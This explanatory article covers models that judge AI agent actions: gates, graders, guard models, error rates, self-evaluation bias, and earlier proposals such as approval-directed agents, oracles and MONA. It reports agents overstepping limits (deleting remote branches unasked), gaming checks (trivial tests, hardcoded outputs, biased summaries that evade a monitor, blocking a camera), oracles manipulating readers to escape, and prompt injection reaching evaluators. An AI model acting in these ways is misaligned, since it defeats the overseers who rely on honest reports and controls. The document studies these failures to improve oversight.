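# Language models that judge the actions of AI agents: restricting the judge's output, and what fails when a model judges itself

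## What an evaluator of agent actions does, and what it may be allowed to say

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many turns. It takes an action, such as running a command, sending a message or editing a file, then reads the result and chooses its next step. The model requests each action through a tool call, which specifies the action and its parameters, and the software around the model carries it out.

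Tool calls change things outside the conversation, and some of those changes are hard to undo. The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve every risky call, but people who face such prompts all day stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Developers have handed much of the checking to an evaluator, a language model that judges an agent's action or its whole run. The evaluator can be a different model from the agent's or a separate call to the same model. Evaluators are also called judges, graders, monitors, reviewers and classifiers. Their use is now common, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced automated approval as the default on most of the company's plans for its coding agent.

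### Three jobs

An evaluator that works as a gate decides whether a tool call may go ahead before it runs. Its verdict comes from a fixed set, such as allow or block. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage commands can do. The other 720 went to an evaluator, which approved 713 and denied 7.

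Scoring a finished run is easier than gating an action in one respect, because the evaluator can inspect what the run did. A gate can look things up too, but it decides before there is an outcome to check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the state the run leaves behind. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the ordinary evaluator as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the material supplied with it (such as a scoring guide or reference answers) and ŷ is the verdict. If x is a transcript, x and C may not show that the reservation is missing from the database. Much of the survey concerns evaluators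 that gather such evidence themselves by rereading files or rerunning code.

Developers also use evaluators to train models. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a set-up, which the company is now retiring, where one model grades the answers of a model in training and the grade serves as the reward that training increases. A flaw in the evaluator does more damage here than a single bad decision, because training can strengthen whatever behaviour exploits the flaw. According to OpenAI's guide, the symptom of this "grader hacking" is high marks from the model grader and low marks from human experts.

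The guide also recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail verdict, because small differences in the score show which changes help during training. A gate needs only pass or fail, since the command either runs or doesn't. How much an evaluator should output therefore depends partly on how the output is used. The two jobs can overlap, though. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing evaluators, a model critiqued each step of recorded runs without seeing any later step, so that the critiques would suit training both gates and models that reward individual steps.

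### Four answers to one proposed action

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents overstepped. In one case, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, stored either locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. Suppose an evaluator reads that command before it runs. Here are four things the evaluator could return.

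| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Block. |
| Verdict with a rationale | Block. The user never mentioned remote branches, and the deletion may destroy colleagues' work. |
| Advice | List the local branches that look finished, and ask the user before deleting anything on the server. |
| Counterfactual | The same command, limited to local branches, would have passed. |

A bare verdict is meant for the software that carries out tool calls, which needs only one word to decide whether to run a command. An output schema (a fixed format with named fields and permitted values) can restrict the evaluator to that word. It also makes failures easy to handle, because the software can fail closed (block the action) if the answer doesn't fit the format. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes this behaviour for reviews that end without a readable verdict.

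The agent can use a rationale to work out what was wrong with the command, and a person who audits the decision later can use it to check whether the objection was sound. Advice is for the agent, and an evaluator whose output goes back to the agent as feedback is a critic. Counterfactuals are useful to a developer who wants to know the boundary between what the evaluator accepts and rejects, or to a user who wants to reword the request. But to the agent, a counterfactual is effectively advice, because it describes the next command to try.

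### Why developers keep the answer narrow

A verdict is easy to score. People label a few hundred actions as dangerous or acceptable, and a program compares the labels with the evaluator's verdicts to compute an error rate that a developer can track across versions. Scoring a paragraph of advice this way requires another judge to decide whether the advice was good. Trębacz and colleagues make a related point about architecture. They write that a separate model call for the approval decision makes the approval policy "easier to evaluate, monitor, and improve".

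Restricting the evaluator's output also limits how much it can steer the agent. A choice between allow and block carries at most one bit of information. If the evaluator may also name which of twenty rules the action broke, it has 21 possible answers, or about 4.4 bits. Free text can carry an entire plan, including someone else's. Prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in content that an agent reads, can also reach an evaluator that reads the same content, and an evaluator that writes free text may pass the instructions on. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas between the steps of a workflow for this reason, since they "eliminate freeform channels" that an attacker could use. A schema limits only what the evaluator can transmit, so an injection can still change its answer from block to allow.

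An evaluator can steer an agent even when no attacker is involved. An engineer at Anthropic built a loop in which one agent designed web pages and a critic scored them and wrote detailed critiques, over 5 to 15 rounds. Both agents had the grading criteria in their prompts, and a phrase in those criteria about museum quality pushed the designs toward one particular look, which the engineer had not fully anticipated. That may be welcome in design work, but in a gate it would mean that the component meant to check the agent's plan was also shaping it.

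A narrow answer also reveals less about what the judge will allow. After a bare "block", the agent can only vary the command and try again, and a cap on refusals limits how long it can do so. Claude Code, for instance, stops relying on its gate after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. With a counterfactual, the agent learns immediately which change would get the command allowed. How much this matters depends on how secret the rules were in the first place. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, any user can print the gate's built-in rules in full, so the gate's short answers conceal at most how the model will apply a rule to a borderline command.

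The last reason is that an evaluator that gives advice helps plan the actions it has to review. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, whereas the evaluator only has to decide whether a proposed action should run. If the evaluator proposes deleting only the local branches and the agent complies, the evaluator must then judge its own suggestion.

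Some evaluators see too little to plan. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a critic that vets the actions of Google's browser agent. It sees only metadata about each action, never the unfiltered web page, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but says it has a simpler job, "just approve or reject an action". With only metadata, it could hardly tell the agent which button to press instead. Yet it still sends feedback to the planning model after a rejection, which suggests that the product's designers did not think a bare "no" was enough.

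### What the agent and the auditor lose

In the branch example, an agent that receives only "block" might switch to local branches, ask the user what "old" meant, look for another command that deletes the same remote branches, or give up on the task. The verdict gives it no reason to choose one of these over another. OpenAI's reviewer gives a rationale with each refusal, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They give no figure for refusals without a rationale, so it is unclear how much the rationale helps.

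A person who audits the decision is even worse off, because "Block" alone does not show whether the cause was the remote server, the loose pattern, or a misreading by the evaluator. In most Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation, a refusal includes the name of the matched rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", but no written explanation. The user can open a list of refused actions and look up the rule's wording. Because the name comes from a finite list, people can score it against labels much as they would a verdict. But the auditor still has to guess which part of a long command triggered the rule.

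Developers can also let an evaluator reason at length but pass on only its conclusion. OpenAI's graders return a list of reasoning steps and a number, and only the number is used as the reward. However, more reasoning does not guarantee a better verdict. The Anthropic engineer watched early versions of an evaluator find real faults in an application, reason that the faults were minor, and approve the work.

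### Counting an evaluator's errors

An evaluator can be wrong in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Evaluator blocks | Evaluator allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable actions | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the evaluator allows, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Some developers instead report recall, the share of dangerous actions it catches, which here is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. An evaluator that allowed every action would be right 95% of the time but would block none of the dangerous ones.

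The share of refusals that are mistakes depends on how common dangerous actions are, even though the two rates do not. Suppose only 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and the two rates stay the same. The evaluator now blocks 8 dangerous actions and about 200 acceptable ones, so roughly 96% of its refusals are mistakes. In the Codex snapshot, a 2% false-positive rate on 720 mostly harmless requests would mean about 14 needless refusals, but the snapshot shows only 7 refusals of any kind.

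Lowering an evaluator's false-positive rate usually raises its false-negative rate, and vice versa. For example, an evaluator scoring risk from 0 to 10 might give two dangerous actions scores of 9 and 4, and three acceptable actions scores of 6, 3 and 1. If the gate blocks every action scored 4 or above, it catches both dangerous actions but also stops one of the three acceptable ones. Raising the threshold to 7 lets all the acceptable actions through, but also one of the two dangerous ones. When Anthropic added a second, more careful stage to its deployed gate, the false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the false-negative rate on a set of 52 real cases of overreach rose from 6.6% to 17%.

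AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate dangerous actions from acceptable ones, wherever the bar is set. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. The five actions above form six such pairs. The score of 9 is higher than all three acceptable scores and the score of 4 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC can be high even when the bar is badly placed, so by itself it is a poor guide to how many dangerous actions a particular gate will let through.

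### Three degrees of separation

An evaluator can be more or less separate from the agent. In the least separate arrangement, the model proposes a command and then rates it in the same conversation, either in the same reply or the next. It can still see all its earlier reasoning, and the command appears as its own. In the second arrangement, the same model rates the command in a new conversation that contains only what the developer includes. The third uses a different model, with different training and possibly a different maker.

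A model can judge its own work more accurately in a fresh conversation than in the one where it did the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code changes. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model had written the change in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in one reply. They attribute the gap to models rating actions more leniently when the actions appear to be their own.

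The evidence is weaker for open-ended review, where the model has to find the errors itself. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had a model review finished work in a new session containing only that work, and reported better results than from review in the original session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed those data, which cover 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors, excluding one run of uncertain origin. The new sessions then scored 28.6% and the original ones 27.1% on F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Both scores are low, and the difference was not statistically significant.

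Starting a fresh conversation doesn't change a model's knowledge or habits, which is the argument for using a different model as the evaluator. In practice, whether the evaluator and the agent are different models can change without anyone deciding it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends its own requests for a verdict to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model is running the agent. If the agent is also Sonnet 5, the evaluator and the agent are the same model in separate conversations. The same happens in most sessions when Sonnet 5 is unavailable, because the software falls back on the agent's model.

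## Early proposals for overseers that only rate or choose

The idea of confining an AI system to ratings or short answers predates today's coding agents. Researchers developed it in several proposals between 2014 and 2025, mostly for much more capable systems. In many of these proposals, an overseer (a person, a group or another model) only rates what the AI system does.

### Taking the action the overseer would rate highest

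Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to specify a goal or suggest an action.

The proposal addresses the danger that an agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its designers would fix it. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently. For example, if the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work and people soon notice.

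One of Christiano's examples shows that the form of the rating matters. An agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best option and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the ratings instead reflect the stakes, a detour always gets 0.999 because it wastes only a few minutes. Driving across still gets 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses, which averages 0.99, so the agent takes the detour. A gate that can only allow or block is as coarse as the first scale, since it doesn't record how bad a blocked action would have been.

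Rating every action would take too much of a person's time. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a system in which one learning program proposes each action and the software usually carries it out. Occasionally the software consults a second program, which can let the action pass or challenge it with an alternative. After a challenge, a human operator scores both actions. Both programs choose as if their choices will be scored, so a few scores can influence many unscored actions.

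The restriction keeps the agent from taking any action whose merit the overseer can't see. In chess, the agent would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

### Choosing from a list of safe answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions, and addresses the possibility that their answers may be dangerous. Here people distrust the system whose output is restricted, whereas they trust Christiano's overseer. Developers treat a modern gate both ways, relying on its judgment but also restricting its output.

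Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest possible reward for escaping confinement, and at least one message exists that would lead people to release it. An oracle free to write anything would send such a message.

The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list that people have drawn up beforehand, containing only answers they are confident are safe. People then act on the answer and watch what happens, and a formula turns the result into a reward. In one example, the oracle picks the company whose shares it predicts will do best over the next week. The reward is 1 for naming the best performer on the list and falls in equal steps to 0 for the worst. If people want more general answers, they can allow any message shorter than the shortest dangerous one, but then they have to estimate how short a dangerous message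 can be.

People can't get answers that aren't on the list, and they also can't safely ask some questions. If investors buy whatever share the oracle names, the oracle can make its answer come true by giving it. The safest questions are those whose best answer stays the best after people hear it. Other questions need extra steps. For example, to find out which research project is most likely to succeed, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice does.

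### How much information short answers carry

A choice among N answers carries at most log₂ N bits, which is one bit for a yes/no verdict and just under 10 bits for a list of 1,000 answers. A paragraph of 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, can carry at most about 1,329 bits. Readable English is more predictable than randomly chosen words, so a real paragraph carries less, but probably still hundreds of bits.

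Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that answers short enough to be safe alone may be dangerous in combination. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. The 32 harmless answers can form 1,024 pairs, some of which may be dangerous. If people can check the first half before they ask for the second, they can reward and shut down each oracle in turn. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can contribute half of a harmful message. A single oracle could also build a harmful message over several questions, so its reward must depend only on its next answer.

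The same arithmetic applies to a gate, so a one-word verdict gives much less protection over a long session than it does once. The 720 verdicts in the Codex snapshot could carry up to 720 bits if the evaluator were free to refuse any number of requests. It refused only 7, but the choice of which 7 could still encode about 54 bits. Nothing suggests that the evaluator was encoding anything, and the agent would have needed to know the code.

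### Rewarding an answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write answers of any length. The design rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, which removes the incentive to manipulate readers. "Counterfactual" here describes the situation the oracle predicts, in which its answer goes unread. The term has a largely different meaning for an evaluator, whose counterfactual is a statement to someone about what it would have approved.

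The procedure runs as follows:

1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. The software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

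The oracle gains no reward by persuading its readers to release it, because its reward is already set to zero by the time they read its answer. It is rewarded for accuracy when its answer is erased unread. If the score in that case is −(F − o)², where o is the oracle's answer, the expected score is −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)². Here E[F] and Var(F) are the mean and variance of F when nobody reads the answer. The oracle controls only the last term, so it maximizes its expected score by answering E[F].

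Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without any prediction therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased unread but not when people read them, as the design implies. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions could have announced 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, but only because the announcement would have raised the profit to 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5).

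The design works only for questions that software can score without human judgment. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be prepared to test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is erased. They also can't ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then base its prediction on people reading the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning, so people need not discard any real answers.

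### Approving each step without seeing where it leads

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward, normally gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. A model can therefore learn plans in which an early step corrupts the scoring of a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when the plan needs at least two steps to work. Their method's name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and they say Christiano's proposal had a similar aim.

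In MONA, the agent takes a step, and the overseer rates how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without observing its consequences. Training then reinforces the step according to this approval and any immediate reward. In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises r(s, a) + V(s′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and V is the expected total of later rewards. MONA replaces V(s′) with the overseer's approval, rᴬ(s, a). The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

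Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In the main experiments, the methods differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In a test-driven development task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent received less reward, but its code did better on high-quality held-out tests.

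In the loan application experiment, the agent summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent scored almost perfectly and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications. The MONA agent scored about 70%, which is roughly the best possible without using nationality.

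In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinarily trained agent still hid the information, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. The agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data released with the original work. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and exploited the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never did this and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

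Those MONA runs used approval computed from a policy known to behave well. Heath also tried a learned overseer, built from simple classifiers that estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended or exploitative behaviour. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result shows that a poor overseer can leave an agent nearly useless, but it is too weak to show that learned approval is safe.

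How well an overseer works depends as much on what it sees as on its skill. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried generating approval by having a frozen model finish the job and scoring its decision. The hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen model by slanting its summaries. A gate avoids this problem by default because it decides before the action runs, but it would lose that advantage if developers trained the agent on scores that reflected how approved actions turned out.

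MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. The agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's way of acting, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. They nevertheless advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and patch reward hacking in those systems.

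The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In a blog post about the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the coding agent sometimes wrote a long chain of conditions that returned the expected output for each test. They add that a path that looks best to people at every step might still end in a reward hack. When a reader asked whether training would teach the agent to fool its judges, Shah replied that this was unlikely with weak agents. An overseer might approve a click on the wrong link, but it would then see the mistake in the history and approve going back. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe and would prevent many silly errors.

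### Rating only what the overseer understands

The main objection to approval is that an overseer can rate well only what it understands. Christiano gives the example of an agent that protects a computer system. The overseer could watch every bit that enters the system and still not recognise an attack. If the overseer approves whenever it notices no attack, the agent can earn approval by disabling the detectors.

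In an online discussion of reward design, a commenter asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to anything it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that had to avoid them would fall behind agents without that restriction. The rule's scope is also unclear, since any action has some consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't.

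The commenter then suggested that the agent could explain each action. Christiano answered that an overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is bad. A second model could argue against the action, but it was an open question whether such debates work. The agent may also have learned complicated patterns from its training data that no explanation would convey.

Another suggestion was that the overseer could ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of it itself. It would make mistakes, but only those it would also make acting alone. Christiano disagreed, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually knows why it works, while someone who is shown the plan may not. He conceded that overseers also rely on experience, approving an action because similar ones have gone well. This brings the danger back even if the overseer never sees the outcome of the action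 it is rating. However, an overseer that ignored experience would limit what the agent could do.

A gate has the same choice when a command is long and obscure. Refusing commands it can't interpret raises its false-positive rate, while approving those that resemble past successes raises its false-negative rate.

Christiano's preferred solution is an overseer that knows everything the agent knows, which developers would strengthen along with the agent. Such an overseer would take a lot of resources to run. Developers can reduce this during training by rating only a sample of actions, but a gate has to judge every action that reaches it. Copies of the agent are an obvious candidate for overseer because they have learned the same things. In the comments on the MONA post, one participant proposed using copies that think for longer than the agent, and another thought this was sensible unless the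 copies would collude.

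## Output formats: labels, scores, reasons and fixed rules

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the tokens. A developer who wants a verdict has to keep the model from writing a long answer and decide whether a label alone is enough.

### Getting one answer from a text generator

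The easiest way to restrict a judge's output is to ask for a format in the prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model that labels content, suggests telling the model to return exactly one character, 0 or 1, with no explanation or punctuation. Models don't always comply, so the software may have to find the verdict in whatever they wrote. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses a parser that tries six patterns in turn, from a verdict in a box to the last appearance of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. The parser must avoid matching "correct" inside "incorrect", and some answers still yield no verdict.

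Constrained decoding keeps the judge's answer in the required format. Before the software picks each token, it rules out those that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest: p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), where the sum covers the permitted tokens. Suppose a schema permits only "allow" and "block", and the model gives "allow" a probability of 0.30, "block" 0.10 and "It", as the start of "It depends", 0.60. The software discards "It", and "allow" rises to 0.75. The answer now fits the schema, but it no longer shows that the model would probably have hedged. Developers can get a similar result by forcing the model to answer through a tool call whose parameters are the verdict's fields, as in Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a programming recipe for content moderation.

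The software can also compute a score from the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible labels, instead of reading its text. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) supply the start of a formatted answer, stop where the label belongs, and compare the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. The programmer has to choose which tokens count as each answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that a careless rule for "no" matches 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including "November". The mistake would have made little difference in that study, where a stricter rule changed AUROC by at most about 0.001.

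Finally, developers can train a model on labelled examples until it gives answers in the right form by habit.

### Guard models

Today's guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy, began with Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). It combined several of these methods. The researchers started from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers trained the model on three quarters of them.

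Llama Guard's prompt contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The first line of the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, so its probability can also be used as a score. If the answer is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. In training, the researchers shuffled the category numbers. They also sometimes deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the list in its prompt.

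OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads a developer's own written policy each time it classifies something, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. The model reasons in a separate channel before it gives its answer. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b version labelled a text correctly under all of several policies in 46.3% of cases, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

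These models were designed for messages and posts. An agent's run can be dangerous even when its final message looks harmless, because a tool call halfway through may do the damage. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents guard models that read the whole run, including the tool descriptions and the results of each action. A run counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, but it counts as safe if the agent spots a malicious instruction and ignores it.

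The laboratory tested its models and others on ATBench, a set of 1,000 synthetic runs, of which 497 are unsafe. Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4% of the unsafe runs and LlamaGuard4 caught 30.9%. The AgentDoG 1.5 model with 4 billion parameters caught 80.3%, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 87.1%. Judging by their published precision, these last two also flagged about 35% and 40% of the safe runs, respectively, which would make them unusable as gates.

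AgentDoG had some advantage on this test because the agent runs it was trained on came from a similar generator. On R-Judge, an older benchmark by other researchers, its accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 97.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As a live safeguard, AgentDoG checks the run just before the agent delivers its final reply. By then the agent has already made its tool calls, so AgentDoG can't block them.

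### Labels, categories, scores and "unsure"

Categories give an auditor more information than a binary label, but models get them wrong more often. The original *AgentDoG* (2026) aimed to diagnose why a run was unsafe, and version 1.5 names one source of risk, one type of failure and one type of harm for each unsafe run. The 4-billion-parameter model identified the source correctly in 75.2% of cases, the harm in 62.9% and the type of failure in only 27.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 33.6%, 30.2% and 13.5% on the same three categories. An auditor should treat these categories as hints about where to look.

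Learning the categories may still improve the binary verdict. A variant of AgentDoG 1.5 trained on both the verdict and the categories judged 78.4% of ATBench runs correctly, up from 72.4%, and wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe runs, down from 35%. Its diagnoses averaged only 20.7% accuracy, but the laboratory had not tuned it for diagnosis.

Numeric scores depend on the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted every rating to the range 1 to 7. The average gap between the judges and human raters was 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93. The scale from −3 to 3 inflated toxicity ratings by 0.31 points on average, probably because models treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. A developer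 who changes a judge's scale therefore has to use data to reset the threshold, because arithmetically converting the old one may put it in the wrong place.

The same models also gave binary verdicts on 600 answers to difficult exam questions. They were given the correct answers, and their verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. However, the share of a judge's errors that were wrong answers it accepted differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, and fell by 28.9 points with a more detailed prompt. Changing the model or prompt can therefore make a gate more lenient while its accuracy stays about the same.

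An "unsure" value lets the judge pass a case to a person. OpenAI's guide recommends routing ambiguous content to manual review, and Temporal's recipe uses the values safe, review and block. This works if someone is available to review the case. If the agent runs unattended and can't wait, the software has to treat "unsure" as either allow or block.

Models may also use the value too often. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested two models from the same family on 300 claims with fixed evidence. About seven in ten claims had a definite answer. The 9-billion-parameter model answered "not enough information" 93 times and was right on 186 claims, while the 27-billion-parameter model gave that answer 151 times and was right on only 156. In a gate, this much caution would bring back the approval prompts that the evaluator was meant to spare people.

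### What moving a threshold costs

Chegini and colleagues measured how many unsafe texts a classifier catches as the allowed false positive rate falls. They trained Llama 3 8B to reason about a text before labeling it, and averaged the results over nine tests. The table applies their rates to a hypothetical 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe.

| Threshold | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, missed | Safe, blocked |
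|---|---|---|---|
| Default (score of 0.5) | 77 | 23 | 1,515 |
| At most 5% of safe requests blocked | 46 | 54 | 495 |
| At most 3% | 32 | 68 | 297 |
| At most 1% | 14 | 86 | 99 |

Moving from the default to the 5% threshold avoids 1,020 false blocks but misses 31 more unsafe requests, which is about 33 false blocks avoided per extra miss. Tightening the threshold from 5% to 3% avoids only about 14 per extra miss, and from 3% to 1% only about 11. A developer who thinks one miss is as bad as 20 false blocks should therefore choose the 5% threshold.

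That choice depends on how common unsafe requests are. If only 10 of the 10,000 were unsafe, each step would prevent about ten times as many false blocks for each extra miss, and the same developer should tighten the threshold to 1%. A threshold that suits a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases can therefore be badly wrong in use. The averages also hide complete failures on two of the nine tests, where the classifier caught nothing at the 1% threshold.

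The source of the score also matters. Chegini and colleagues compared token probabilities with confidence levels that the models stated in words or numbers. Token probabilities were much better at low false-positive rates. At a 1% false-positive rate, stated confidence caught no unsafe cases on several datasets.

### Whether to reason before the verdict

A model generates text from left to right, so its reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes first. A rationale written afterward can only explain or excuse the verdict. OpenAI's guide recommends having gpt-oss-safeguard decide and then justify briefly, which is reasonable because the model has already reasoned in a separate channel. A model without such a channel gives its verdict before any reasoning if the verdict is the first field in the schema.

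Reasoning before giving a verdict usually raises accuracy, but Chegini and colleagues found that it can also make a classifier miss more unsafe texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, their classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts when it reasoned first and 40.0% when it answered directly. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the model's estimate of the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A threshold can't separate errors from correct verdicts when the model is equally confident in both. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefit of each.

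Scores that bunch together are a problem for a developer who needs a finely graded score. They don't affect a gate that uses only the yes/no answer, and the gate benefits from the higher accuracy. The models in the experiment were also fairly small and are no longer recent.

Evidence from other judges is mixed on whether giving reasons before the verdict helps. AgentDoG 1.5 puts a rationale before the label, unlike the first version, and its accuracy on ATBench is 72.4%, up from 64.0%. The laboratory also changed the underlying model and the training data, so the gain can't all be attributed to the order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges wrote before their verdicts. On hard comparisons, weaker models became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed steady or improved slightly.

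Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that setting the models' reasoning effort to low instead of medium affected neither accuracy nor leniency. But their judges had the correct answer to compare with, so they had little to work out. The finding may not apply to a gate that has to interpret an obscure command without a correct answer. Claude Code's gate gives a quick verdict first, then a reasoned one for the actions it flags.

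### Whether strict formats reduce accuracy

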